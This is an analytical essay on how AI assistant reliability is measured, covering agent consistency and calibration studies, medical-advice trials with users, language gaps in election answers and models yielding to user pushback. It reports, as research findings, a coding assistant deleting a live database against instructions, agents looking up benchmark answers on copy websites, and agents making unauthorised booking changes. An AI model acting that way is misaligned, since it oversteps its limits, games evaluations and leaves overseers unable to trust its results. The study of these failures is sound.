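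Consistency also depends on the task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives the model an overall consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's booking system leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong than the open web does. Each of the twelve measures is an average over a benchmark's tasks, so it depends on the task mix, as a success rate does. Splitting reliability into dimensions therefore adds to the case for reporting it by task.

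A model can also score high on consistency because it fails consistently. On τ-bench, Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5 percent, and Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 20.5 percent for that much older model. Their outcome consistency is similar, at 0.83 and 0.76. The similarity is partly arithmetic, because at an accuracy of $A$ the score can't fall below $(2A-1)^2$, which is 0 at 50 percent and 0.36 at either 20 or 80 percent. The study found that small models are often as consistent as large ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to the larger models having more ways to solve a task, but some of it may reflect how often the small models fail.

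Prompt robustness on GAIA ranges from 0.66 to 1.00 across the 15 models. Rewording the prompts cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 46.7 percent to about 32 percent, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 79 to about 70. Most leading models lost little on τ-bench, where an agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few valid actions to choose from, while on GAIA it may start a different web search. Some of the effect could come from rewordings that change the task. One of the paper's examples asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording by GPT-4o mentions France and Paris, which gives away two of the steps.

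Agents seemed to cope well with technical faults. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95 percent of their accuracy. But the test was mild because, according to the published code, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The retries have a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of success. All three fail in about a tenth of cases, and only about 2 percent of all calls return an error to the agent. The result shows that agents can handle an occasional fault, but a tool that stays broken for an hour would be a harder test.

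The study's main claim is that over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. However, a gain of 0.1 on a reliability index is not comparable with a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy. All 15 models have overall reliability between 0.69 and 0.85 on GAIA, including one that answers only 12.9 percent of questions correctly, so the index leaves little room for a steep rise. It may be fairer to compare how much of the remaining shortfall disappeared. Between Google's two Flash models, the error rate fell by 61 percent and the distance from perfect reliability fell by 38 percent, so reliability did improve, though less than accuracy.

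### Confidence in each answer

A confidence attached to each answer is meant to estimate local reliability, the chance of a right result on the user's current task. If it were accurate, the user would hardly need a published success rate for the model or for a class of tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues measure two properties of such estimates. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed success, so that answers with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate

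$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers are in bin $b$, $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are right. Discrimination is whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The Brier score, which the study uses as its overall measure of predictability, covers both. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

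An agent can have one property without the other. Suppose two agents each get 80 of 100 tasks right.

| Confidence the agent gives | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 95% for right answers, 30% for wrong ones | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The agent that always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it only repeats its average success rate. For the user in the earlier example, who gains 1 from a right answer and loses 4 from a wrong one, relying on it yields an average gain of zero. With the other agent, the same user can accept only the answers given at 95 percent and gain 0.80 per task, even though that agent is less well calibrated.

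In the study, Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after it finished its task, with the record of its work still available to it. They chose self-assessment over more sophisticated methods, such as reading probabilities from inside the model or having a second model judge the work. People who use the leading models through ordinary interfaces can't look inside them, and a second model adds cost and delay. A rating given afterwards comes too late for some purposes; for example, the agent may already have cancelled a customer's flight.

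Recent models, especially Anthropic's, are noticeably better calibrated, meaning they estimate their overall success rate more accurately. Older models often reported high confidence on tasks they had failed. Discrimination, the ability to tell failures from successes, has not clearly improved on GAIA, and it has worsened in some of the newest models, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, from 0.57 in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* to 0.72 on the matching GPT-5.5 page. Even so, most models' confidence on τ-bench was little help in deciding which results to accept.

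The GAIA scores also make it possible to compare confidence with a plain published rate. If an agent gave its own average accuracy $A$ as its confidence in every answer, its Brier score would be

$$1 - A(1-A)$$

Gemini 3.5 Flash would have scored 0.84 if it had always reported its average accuracy as its confidence, but its actual confidence scored 0.80. For GPT-5.5, the constant figure would have scored 0.77, and the actual confidence scored 0.80. Of the 15 models, only GPT-5.5 and one other scored clearly higher with their actual confidence than with the constant figure, and 12 scored lower. For most of these agents, then, the average success rate was a better guide to how likely an answer was to be right than the agent's own confidence.

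This gives the single figure only limited support, because the comparison uses each model's accuracy on the same questions, and a user with different questions wouldn't have that number. The problem is also partly fixable. Most of the models can partly tell right answers from wrong ones on GAIA, with discrimination above 0.7, but they lose the benefit because their confidence is too high or too low. A firm with enough past results could correct for that, for example by reading "90 percent" as 65 percent if such answers had been right 65 percent of the time, but a person using a chat window usually has no such records.

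Errors in a benchmark can make these scores misleadingly low. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is rightly confident seems overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictability was 0.56 on the original set of τ-bench airline tasks and 0.78 on the 26 verified ones.

### An overall score that leaves out safety

Rabanser and colleagues also combine their measures into one overall reliability score, the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. They use it to compare agents, but advise people to look at the individual measures that matter for their purpose. One model that answered only 25.7 percent of GAIA questions correctly has an overall score of 0.82, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 76.2 percent correctly. The group deliberately measured reliability separately from capability, so the overall score isn't enough to choose an agent without also checking its accuracy.

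They keep safety out of the average. Their safety score follows the usual formula for risk:

$$1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \text{average severity of a violation}$$

GPT-4o checks the record of each run for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission or refunding the wrong amount. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. Rabanser and colleagues worry about an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. Its safety score would be 0.99, and if safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the catastrophes would lower that score by only 0.0025. They therefore treat safety as a constraint that an agent must meet, whatever its other scores.

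The paper's safety score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4 percent of its runs also scores 0.99, and most firms would much prefer it to the one that causes catastrophes. The paper also counts violations by severity, which is more useful here. Newer models break rules much less often, but their violations are nearly as serious. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in 6 percent, but the average severity fell only from 0.7 to 0.6. The most common violation is a wrong charge or refund.

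The paper's introduction mentions worse cases, including a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues think their measures could have revealed that weakness before release. That seems plausible for a test that checks for destructive actions, but they made this claim after the incident and did not run the measures on Replit's system.

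### Objections and replies

Rabanser and colleagues agree that greater capability would make separate measures of reliability redundant, but only if it brought perfect accuracy. An agent that was always right would also be consistent, and it could truthfully give 100 percent confidence every time. Below perfect accuracy, a steady agent and an erratic one can be equally accurate and still need different precautions. In their essay, they estimate that high-stakes work without supervision would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent before the pattern of failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. They don't believe a straight-line projection of their own results, which they acknowledge would reach perfect reliability in about three years, because they expect going from 99 to 99.9 percent to be about as hard as going from 90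 to 99.

The objection gets stronger well before accuracy reaches 100 percent. Outcome consistency can't be lower than 0.81 at 95 percent accuracy, or lower than 0.96 at 99 percent, so agents with the same accuracy can differ less in consistency as accuracy rises. How much the remaining difference matters depends on the user. Someone who asks for a few summaries a week can probably ignore it at 99 percent. A company with a million requests still has 10,000 failures, and it can prevent many more of them if they keep happening on the same tasks.

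Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. A brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time, and an agent that always follows the same steps may adapt badly when something gets in its way. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can drop or reweight any measure that conflicts with their goals. This is reasonable, but the overall score then depends on who calculates it, much as a success rate depends on the user's task mix. The objection also applies more to measures that compare an agent's actions from run to run, which would penalise a tool that came up with different good ideas every time. Outcome consistency would give that tool full marks because it only records whether each run succeeded.

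Two benchmarks are also very few, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. Neither includes much of what people ask an assistant to do, such as rewriting a letter, and the group tried only one set of supporting software for each. These limits hardly affect the argument that accuracy doesn't capture all of reliability, because the example of the steady and erratic agents shows that without any benchmark. They matter much more for the claim that reliability is improving slowly, which rests on 191 tasks.

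The τ-bench part is especially small. The accuracies and violation rates on the tracker are all multiples of 1/78, which fits three runs of 26 tasks but not five. If there were three runs, the difference in outcome consistency between GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku is the difference between five tasks with mixed results and seven. On GAIA, the group discovered while preparing the final version that agents could find the correct answers in a file stored next to the task or on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and that many had gone straight to such a website. The group removed the answers from the file and blocked the common sites before publishing the current scores.

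## How wording, repetition and the user change accuracy

The agents in the Princeton tests never talked to a real person. Real users may leave out an important detail, ask in Spanish or argue with a correct answer. The more these things change an assistant's success rate, the less accurately a published figure describes how it performs for them.

### The same models with and without people

The clearest measurement of how much the user affects accuracy comes from a study of medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten short medical scenarios each. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five next steps, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right step for each scenario, and four others had listed the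 relevant conditions. Some participants were randomly assigned GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

When given the full text of each scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right next step in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group did about as well as these users on the next step and significantly better on the conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs, though it still named one in fewer than 48 percent of cases.

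In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition between 66 and 73 percent of the time, about 26 points less often than when they had the full text. When the model had mentioned a relevant condition, participants named one in at most about half of the conversations, so more accuracy was lost at this step than at the first.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the necessary information, and in seven of those 16 the participant mentioned more symptoms later. In one case described in CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, the model suggested indigestion to a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains but left out details about their location and frequency. Those details would probably have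 pointed to gallstones.

Giving a model the facts in pieces can also lower its performance, even when the user eventually supplies all of them. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions into parts and gave them to models over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent across six kinds of task, mostly because the results became more erratic.

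Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 percent were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The drop from 95 percent to under 35 may overstate how much users lowered accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any one of the listed conditions matched, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of what to do next is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick exactly one option. On that measure, people using the models scored at least 12 percentage points below the models alone, although the difference was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

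In one case, two participants sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean attributed the difference to small changes in wording. That may be right, but the same message sent twice can also get two different answers, so one pair of messages isn't enough to tell whether the cause was wording or chance.

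OpenAI replied, according to CNA, that it had phased out the tested model and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. It also said that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The objection about the model's age is fair, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Follow-up questions should help when people leave out symptoms, but they would help less when someone gets the right suggestion and doesn't recognise it, which was the larger problem. OpenAI's evidence is its own internal data, and only a new trial with members of the public would show how much the newer models have improved people's decisions.

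Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor simulated users reliably predicted how people would do in such trials. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on exam questions about the same conditions, while people using it scored below 20. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, far more often than real people did, and for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario they chose the right next step either every time or never. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario was unrelated to people's success. A success rate measured with simulated users therefore can't replace one measured with people, at least for this kind of task and this simulation.

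### Asking the same question again

A user may get different answers without changing a word. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* reports a study by Mesut Cicek and colleagues, who took 719 hypotheses from business research papers and asked ChatGPT ten times, in the same words, whether the research had supported each one. They used ChatGPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and repeated the test with GPT-5 mini a year later.

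| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses judged correctly all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Correct answers on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

If the 2025 model had been 80 percent likely to judge each hypothesis correctly on each run, it would have judged only 11 percent of them correctly all ten times ($0.8^{10}$). It actually did so for 72.9 percent, so its success depended much more on the hypothesis than on the run. The other 27.1 percent of hypotheses contributed only 7.1 points to its 80 percent accuracy, which means it was right on those about 26 percent of the time. The model repeated most of its errors when the researchers asked again, so a user who took the majority verdict of ten answers would probably have removed few of them.

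The low score on unsupported hypotheses also changes what the 80 percent means. Unsupported hypotheses could have made up at most about 24 percent of the total, because with a larger share the model's accuracy would have been below 80 percent even if it had been right about every supported hypothesis. Someone who always answered yes would therefore have been right at least about 76 percent of the time and would have been perfectly consistent. The model was at most slightly more accurate than that. On a set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported hypotheses, its accuracy would have been at most about 58 percent.

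Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that a supported hypothesis isn't necessarily true. GPT-5 mini was also a small model and is now more than a year old. But a test that only repeats the same question wouldn't detect a consistent tendency to say yes, and that tendency would matter a great deal to someone using the assistant to find weak claims.

### Asking on a different day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. In its Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, TRT Haber names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and says the test began in mid-July. If all five answered every question each day, that makes about 7,700 answers.

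Many of the answers Full Fact got from the chatbots were reliable, and none of the chatbots repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But when asked which year England had last won a major football trophy, several chatbots gave the correct answer, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. On 4 August, Gemini gave a wrong number of small-boat arrivals for the first half of the year. It had subtracted July's arrivals from the total up to 1 August, so its figure still included the arrivals on 1 August.

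These examples have different causes. The football answers might vary by chance, as Cicek's did. The chatbot was wrong about the prime minister because its information was out of date. A developer may also have updated the model, or a web search may have found different pages. Testers can't separate these causes by asking each question once a day. They could ask it several times on the same day to see how much the answers vary when the news hasn't changed, and then compare the days.

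In an earlier trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models about claims they were about to debunk, then asked again after publishing their articles. They recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some of the chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing the new article. An assistant's success rate on breaking news can therefore rise within a week even if the developer changes nothing.

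The daily benchmark is better at showing that answers change than at estimating an overall success rate, because its 7,700 answers cover only 22 questions. It also shows that an accuracy figure for questions about current rules and statistics needs to be reported with a date.

### Asking in another language

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, compared AI models' answers in English and Spanish before the US midterm elections. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states in both languages, producing 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the questions for each state were ordinary ones, such as whether a person can vote by mail, and five contained false or misleading claims. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with reference answers they had checked against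 official sources.

In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 55 percent in Spanish. The researchers asked each question only once, so some differences on individual questions are due to chance, but a gap of 16 points over 900 answers in each language is far too large to be due to chance.

The size of the gap between English and Spanish depends on how failure is defined. About 64 percent of the gap came from answers that were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. If only outdated and inaccurate answers count as failures, the failure rate is 12 percent in English and 18 percent in Spanish, a gap of six points.

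The drop in accuracy from English to Spanish also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 dropped from 89 to 82 percent, which could be chance with 150 answers in each language. Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 61 to 38 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 64 to 40. No single correction would therefore turn an English success rate into a Spanish one, even for these 150 questions. On the misleading questions, the models refuted the false claim almost as often in Spanish (89 percent) as in English (91 percent).

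According to Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*, the University College London and UNESCO report *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* (2026) found that accuracy on climate questions averaged 88.6 percent in English and was comparable in Spanish, French and Portuguese. It was lower in Hindi and Bengali (83.6 percent), Urdu (81.4 percent) and Swahili (78.3 percent). Asking in Spanish instead of English thus lowered accuracy a lot on local voting rules but only a little on climate science. The difference may come from the subject, since voting rules change often and differ between states, from the scoring, since the election audit also required complete answers, or from both.

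Averages for each language also hide changes in individual answers. According to a Russian news article, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), the same model answered nearly half of the climate questions differently depending on the language. The researchers compared 13 languages, so the share could be this high even if each language rarely produced a different answer. If each of the 12 other languages had an independent 5 percent chance of differing from English, about 46 percent of questions would get at least one different answer. Someone who uses two languages would see far fewer disagreements.

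The election audit also includes a small comparison of direct and broad questions within each language. Utah's mail ballots have a field for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the voter's signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, nine of 36 answers mentioned the number, and only four of those nine explained the signature check. So a voter who already suspected a problem with the number would usually get the whole rule, while one who asked generally might learn only that the number was required.

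### Objecting to an answer

The climate report also tested what happens when a user argues. The researchers had 15 models judge common misconceptions, such as the claim that carbon dioxide isn't the main cause of climate change. The user first claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a climate sceptic, which made no difference to accuracy, according to *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате*. When the user then disputed the correct answers over several rounds, all 15 models agreed with the misconceptions more often. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* puts the fall in accuracy at 31 to 35 percentage points.

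When a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection in eight out of ten cases. News outlets have misreported this figure. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reports that eight out of ten systems changed their responses, and Hindustan Times reports that models abandoned the facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. If models had abandoned four fifths of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen from about 90 percent to under 20, far more than the reported fall. The first objection probably lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 points, and later rounds probably account for the rest of the fall.

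That is still a large effect for one sentence from a user who offers no evidence. How much it lowers an overall success rate depends on how often users object to correct answers. If they object in 5 percent of conversations, the overall rate falls by less than two points. But accuracy falls by about 33 points for users who defend a false belief, and they may be the ones who most need the right answer.

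A user's objection can also improve accuracy when the assistant's first answer was wrong. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports tests of seven models, all now old, in long conversations. Four corrected their errors every time they got a second chance, while some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. All seven were easier to mislead on obscure topics.

Suppose an assistant is right with probability $A$ and a user objects to every answer. If the assistant gives up a share $g$ of its right answers and corrects a share $f$ of its wrong ones, its new accuracy is

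$$A' = A(1-g) + (1-A)f$$

Suppose an assistant's initial accuracy $A$ is 90 percent and the user objects to every answer. If the assistant corrects all of its wrong answers ($f$ = 100 percent) but gives up one third of its right ones ($g$ = 1/3), accuracy drops to 70 percent. Objecting to every answer would raise accuracy only if the assistant gave up fewer than one in nine of its right answers. The more accurate the assistant is initially, the more harm routine objections do, unless it is also less likely to give up right answers.

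The user's effect on some products may depend on more than one stated belief. In Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025), investigators posed to chatbots as either a conventional user or one with conspiratorial beliefs, without mentioning climate. Grok endorsed conspiracy theories to the conspiratorial user, while Meta AI recommended similar sources to both. This doesn't contradict the climate report's finding that a claimed identity made no difference, because the report scored judgments on fixed claims, while Global Witness looked at open-ended advice, where a chatbot has much more room to adapt to its user.

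*Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the language of a prompt changed how often three models agreed with the user. It also found signs that developers' methods for reducing such agreement work better in English and other languages with plenty of training text. A test of pushback in English could therefore overstate how often an assistant keeps its answer when a user challenges it in Yoruba or Hindi.

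### How much of the variation comes from the scoring

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar and colleagues varied the layout of prompts, such as the spacing and punctuation between parts of a question. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on a task differed by up to 76 percentage points between layouts that a person would consider equivalent.

Hua and colleagues replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that scoring methods caused much of this sensitivity. Many benchmarks look for an exact string, or compare the probabilities a model gives to the options without letting it write an answer. Suppose the right answer is option C, Paris. If a new layout leads the model to write "Paris" instead of "C", a scorer that accepts only "C" marks the answer wrong. When Hua and colleagues had a language model judge the meaning of the answers, the differences between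 prompts shrank substantially and model rankings became more stable.

This objection applies well to the layout studies but only weakly to most of the results above. Human analysts coded the answers to ordinary election questions. Bean and colleagues used software to match conditions, but they checked it against 200 answers scored by hand. In that check, 95.8 percent of the matches it accepted were correct, and it found 95.8 percent of the answers that should have matched. Errors that small can't produce a 60-point gap or explain why people chose the wrong next step from a list of five.

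The pushback results are harder to judge because they depend on how replies are scored. *FIGS* (2026) criticises earlier tests for mainly recording whether the final answer changes, without separating sympathy for a user's concern from agreement with an unsupported claim. A careless scorer could mistake a polite reply for agreement and exaggerate the problem. Scoring can also hide failures if a reply counts as a success because it contains a correction, even though the user missed it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined replies to false statements in five languages and found that models often obscured their corrections with affirmative or indirect phrasing. In a study with 300 people, the phrasing was related to how well the replies corrected their beliefs.

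Scoring is a much bigger problem when people compare figures from different studies. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports a May 2026 audit by the company Forum AI, in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A month later, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue classed 12 percent of English answers as outdated or inaccurate. Forum AI graded answers with its own AI model and asked different questions, so the two figures can't show whether chatbots improved in June. The gap between English and Spanish in the institute's election audit is safer evidence because the same analysts applied the same rules to both languages.

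### Which effects are shrinking

Newer models generally vary less when a person repeats or rewords a question. The share of hypotheses judged correctly every time was 6.6 points higher for the newer of the two models Cicek tested. In the Princeton tests, rewording lowered the score of Google's newer Flash model by nearly ten points, and the older one's by more. Each comparison covers only one pair of models, but the trend probably hasn't reversed since.

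The gap between English and Spanish answers has not closed. Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* describes an earlier audit of five models, in which 43 percent of English answers and 52 percent of Spanish answers contained inaccurate information. On the closest measure in the 2026 audit, outdated or inaccurate answers, the gap was six points rather than nine, but the questions and scoring differ too much to call this progress. The much larger gap in complete answers remains. De la Fuente and colleagues doubt that general improvement in models will remove it, because the Spanish answers mostly failed by leaving information out.

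Pushback also still has a large effect, since all 15 models in the November 2026 report gave way more often under pressure. The effect of the user is the least certain, because the only measurement here with a large sample of the public used models from 2024, and newer models probably ask better questions.

### A range instead of a point

Sclar and colleagues proposed that testers report the range of scores across many plausible prompt formats. A buyer could then see whether one assistant beats another under most wordings or only under the one the tester happened to choose. This would improve on a single score, but the range can still be misleadingly narrow.

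Suppose a tester asks two assistants 100 factual questions, each in ten wordings.

| | Right in all ten wordings | Right in eight of ten | Right in none | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 86 questions | 0 | 14 questions | 86% |
| Assistant B | 70 questions | 20 questions | 10 questions | 86% |

Assistant A scores 86 percent under every wording. Assistant B can too, if its failures are spread evenly across the wordings, and the range is then zero for both. But for a fifth of the questions put to assistant B, the result depends on the wording. The share of questions in each column would be more useful to a user than the range, because it shows how often rephrasing a question could change the result.

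A range can also be too wide. If the tester used a different set of 100 questions for each of the ten wordings, an assistant with a true success rate of 86 percent would typically have a gap of about 11 points between its highest and lowest scores by chance alone. Using the same questions throughout and repeating each wording avoids most of this chance variation. The range also widens as the tester tries more wordings, so reports should state the number of wordings alongside it.

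Rewording the scenarios would not have revealed the main problem in the Oxford study, because a reworded scenario still contains all the symptoms. Only a test with people can show what they leave out and which suggestions they ignore. Such a test need not cost much. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, about £2,900 in total, and 600 responses per group are enough to estimate a rate of 34 percent to within about four points. Time was a bigger obstacle. They collected the data in eight weeks, but the paper came out 16 months later, after OpenAI had replaced the model.

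## Whether reporting by task class would work

If providers reported a success rate for each category of task, as Gans asks, an accountant could look mainly at the rate for calculations and a copywriter at the rate for rewriting. The idea is older than chatbots but harder to apply to them, because an assistant has thousands of tasks rather than the single task of a photo classifier.

### What the proposals would print

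Researchers first asked for broken-down results because of systems that did a single task. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90 percent accuracy. It misclassified 34.5 percent of women with darker skin and 0.8 percent of men with lighter skin. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card to show results separately for different groups of people. Developers still use the name, but the cards mentioned earlier gave only single scores.

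Burnell and colleagues want developers to go beyond a table of task classes and release the result on every test question, labelled with the features that might affect performance, so that outsiders can sort the results themselves. They cite an analysis that found that only 4 percent of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. They also describe an AI that was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the totals would have no reason to keep the radiologists alongside the AI. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* makes the same recommendation and presents OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items.

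Another proposal sorts questions by what they demand of a model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ADeLe, which uses 18 scales. Most cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, or fields of knowledge. A language model rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on every scale, following written descriptions of the levels. An AI's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. An AI with a reasoning ability of 2 will probably fail a question that needs level 4, and the gap explains why. The report on a model would be a profile of 18 numbers.

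*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made at OpenAI, groups tasks by occupation. It covers 44 occupations, with tasks that experienced professionals drew from their own work. Graders compare the model's work with a professional's, so a property manager could see how often the model's work is as good as a colleague's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations.

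In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead of a test. They sampled about a million from one week on Claude.ai in November 2025 and had Claude judge whether each had succeeded. Claude judged 67 percent successful overall, compared with 78 percent of those about managing personal life and 61 percent of those about developing software. These figures are close to what a table by task class would contain, although they come from models that are no longer the newest.

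### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act will require providers to declare accuracy only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which providers must declare in the instructions for use, along with the metrics they used. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. The first of these duties were due in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

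The Act ties these duties to a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies. For a program that ranks applicants, that purpose determines what the program does and much of the mix of tasks it handles. A general-purpose assistant has no such purpose, and a user would learn little about its reliability on either holiday plans or tax questions from an accuracy level that covered both. If a firm builds an applicant-ranking tool on the same assistant, the tool has an intended purpose, and the firm will have to declare its accuracy. The law therefore calls for something like a class rate where somebody has already narrowed the task. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models require technical documentation, but not a public success rate for each kind of task.

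The US standards institute, NIST, has published voluntary guidance for developers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide to testing language models. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for fitting tests to a particular application. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February guide by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), discusses what an accuracy figure is supposed to measure and is directly relevant to how many tests a task class needs.

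### Topic, difficulty or length

A success rate for a class of tasks is most useful when the tasks are about equally likely to succeed. The Economic Index can be used to compare several ways of sorting tasks on the same kind of data.

| Sorted by | Groups compared | Success rates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic (Claude.ai) | Personal life management, software development | 78%, 61% | 17 points |
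| Time a person would need (API) | Under one hour, five hours or more | about 60%, about 45% | 15 points |
| Schooling needed to understand the request (Claude.ai) | Less than high school, college | 70%, 66% | 4 points |
| Product | Claude.ai, API | 67%, 49% | 18 points |

Companies use the API to build Claude into their own software. The API's success rates may be lower partly because the data contain only single requests and replies, whereas Claude.ai users can correct the assistant. Conversation also weakens the effect of task length. The fitted line falls to 50 percent success at 3.5 hours in the API data, but would not do so until about 19 hours on Claude.ai. Length may therefore be a good way to sort automated jobs but not conversations. All the gaps could be larger for a fixed set of tasks because, as Appel and colleagues point out, people choose what to bring to Claude and may avoid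 tasks they expect it to fail.

Users recognise topics, but the tasks within a topic can differ greatly in difficulty. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90 percent on one test of "reasoning" and below 15 percent on another, because the tests demand different levels of reasoning. Success rates also vary somewhat by user. In its March report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026) found that, within narrowly defined tasks, people who had signed up at least six months earlier had a success rate about 3 percentage points higher, which is small compared with the gap between topics.

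Tasks that are hard for people aren't necessarily hard for models, so sorting tasks by human difficulty ratings may not solve the problem. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the February guide, describes results for 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions, so on this test the topic was a better guide to difficulty than the labels.

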